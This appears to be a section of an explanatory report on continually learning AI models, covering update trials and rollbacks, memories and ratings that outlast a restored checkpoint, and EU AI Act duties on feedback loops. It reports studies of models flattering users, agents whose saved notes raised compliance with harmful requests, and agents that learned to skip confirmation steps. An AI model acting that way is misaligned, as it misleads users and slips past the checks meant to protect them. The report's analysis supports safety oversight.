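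A trial also misses faults that users like, as OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o did. Kireyev's results suggest that a version that stopped refusing requests it should refuse could keep more people talking and so look like an improvement. The rules for ending a trial should therefore include evidence that does not depend on users' approval, such as trained reviewers' readings of a random sample of conversations.

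**Expand or restore.** If the results are good, the developer gives the update to more people in stages and keeps watching, because slow harms may take weeks to appear. If they are bad, it restores an earlier checkpoint. *The Frontier Must Grow* does this by pointing the product back to the version the current one was trained from. That works for a sudden fault but hardly helps with gradual drift. In the example above, going back one step from update 30 recovers only 0.3 of the 9 lost points. The developer needs to return to update 3, the last version within the limit, and lose everything useful the model has learned since.

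### What a restored checkpoint leaves behind

Restoring a checkpoint resets the weights. It does not reset the data that the faulty version produced or the people who used it.

Stored memories can change a model's behaviour even when its weights stay the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let AI agents save notes from harmless tasks and consult them later. They measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests in a web browser. With the notes, the rate rose from 37 to 51 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38 and 17 per cent, so the content of the notes caused the increases. The notes mostly described how to complete a task and contained little guidance on when to stop. In a simulated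 household, the agents did not become safer again as they continued working.

Newer agents have similar problems. In *SEABench* (2026), a test of agents that update themselves, some agents saved lessons that let them skip a confirmation when a task was urgent or reused an earlier procedure. Agents that updated their memories failed in 37 per cent of 240 cases. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that an attempt to fix an agent's use of its memories did not fully restore its original level of safety.

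After restoring a checkpoint, a developer still has to deal with the memories that the faulty version wrote. Deleting them all would also delete genuine requests, such as a user's request to be addressed differently. If each memory is labelled with the version that wrote it, the developer can at least find the suspect ones and check them.

Logged data can bring a fault back after an update is reversed. If users gave a flattering version of the model a million thumbs up, those ratings are still in the logs after the developer removes that version, and the next round of training may use them. The developer should record which version produced each answer, then exclude the faulty version's ratings or give them less weight. It should also check any separate model that learned to predict approval from the same ratings. It has much less control over answers that people have posted online, which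 other developers may collect.

**Users' habits** also remain after an update is reversed. In the picture game described earlier, people still preferred the chatbot's words after they had stopped talking to it. Users who have found that objecting to a refusal works will probably keep objecting, so the restored model will face the same pressure that taught the updated one to give in. Some may also give the restored model lower ratings because they miss being flattered. Reversing the update also doesn't undo decisions that people have already made on bad advice.

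### What European law requires

Many AI rules depend on testing a model before people use it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that continual learning could undermine this approach, because a safe model could later lose its safety training or learn from malicious users. The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for systems that continue to learn after sale, but they cover only "high-risk" systems.

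*Article 15* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design such systems to prevent, or at least minimize, "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". The Act calls these feedback loops, and developers must take suitable measures against any that remain. The wording fits a hiring tool that learns from its own past recommendations. It also seems to fit a system that learns from people who have adopted its language, if its output was biased.

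Under Article 43 of the Act, a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the developer decided on it before the original assessment and described it in the technical documents. The FDA, the American medical regulator, proposed a similar arrangement in 2019. As Feng and colleagues describe it, a company would list the changes it expected and the procedure for checking them, then make those changes without asking permission again. They note that this gives companies a reason to make the list as broad as possible. A developer cannot list next year's slang, but it could perhaps specify which kinds of usage the model may learn, how far its scores may fall and when it must stop learning.

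None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on monitoring high-risk systems after sale.

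Other parts of the Act do apply. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, lists the bans on certain practices and the duties for general-purpose models among the rules the amendment left in place. Most transparency rules, including the duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI, took effect on 2 August 2026. Text generators already on sale by then had until 2 December to start marking their output as artificial.

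Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for, so a general chatbot does not fall into that category merely because it learns from its users. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. A company that turns a chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would therefore come under the high-risk rules. The model behind a general chatbot still comes under the rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but those rules contain no equivalent of the passage on feedback loops.

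Some high-risk systems may also stay outside the new duties for years. If a system is on sale before the relevant date, the duties generally apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Neither the amended article nor the accompanying explanation specifies whether thousands of small weight updates add up to a significant design change.
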